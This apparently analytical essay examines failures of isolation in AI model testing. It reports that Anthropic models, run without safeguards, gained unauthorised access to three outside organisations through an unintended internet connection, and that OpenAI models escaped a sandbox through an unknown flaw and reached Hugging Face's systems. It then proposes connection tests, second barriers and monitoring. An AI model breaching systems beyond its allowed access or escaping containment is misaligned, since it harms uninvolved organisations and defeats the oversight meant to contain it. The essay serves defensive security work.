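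According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The tests relied on isolation that nobody had ensured. The lack of isolation mattered more than it would have in an ordinary product because, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, safeguards were not restricting the models at the time. Testers often remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, which leaves isolation to provide most of the protection.

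Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had gained unauthorised access. Four of the six involved access to the same organisation. A trial of a few hundred runs would probably have shown nothing wrong, so the companies needed to check the connection directly rather than rely on uneventful runs as evidence of isolation.

CoSAI's rule would have helped here, because isolation is a component that can have one accountable party. But naming a party doesn't prove that it has done the work, or that both companies mean the same thing by "isolated". A handover record could state the assumption that the environment has no route to the internet, name the company that secures it, and require a test before every run. Software could try a harmless outside connection and block the run if the connection succeeds. Both companies should receive the result.

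The standards already contain most of this advice. Booth and colleagues give high priority to separating and protecting each development environment, including those for testing, and to monitoring them for suspicious activity. ETSI says that operators should obtain assurance when an outside company is responsible for a risk. Neither requires the operator and the outside company to test the boundary together.

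The same record would not have been enough in the incident that led to Anthropic's review. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The isolation existed, but a simple connection test could have missed its flaw. Protection against unknown flaws requires a second, independent barrier and monitoring that stops a run when a model reaches something outside the test.

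Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's disclosure and encouraged other laboratories to conduct similar reviews. The incident at OpenAI had led Anthropic, a competitor, to discover its own, which was possible because Anthropic had kept transcripts of its tests. The discovery also depended on OpenAI choosing to publish, and on Anthropic recognising that the same assumption might be false in its own tests.

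The three organisations were neither customers nor users of the models, so a threat model that listed only those groups would have omitted them. A diagram of the test environment should include the outside world as an external entity even when nobody intends to connect to it. According to Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic notified the organisations, suspended its cybersecurity evaluations and strengthened its controls. Suspending the tests was the right interim restriction. They should resume only after a successful check of the isolation itself, because another written assurance could rest on the same misunderstanding.
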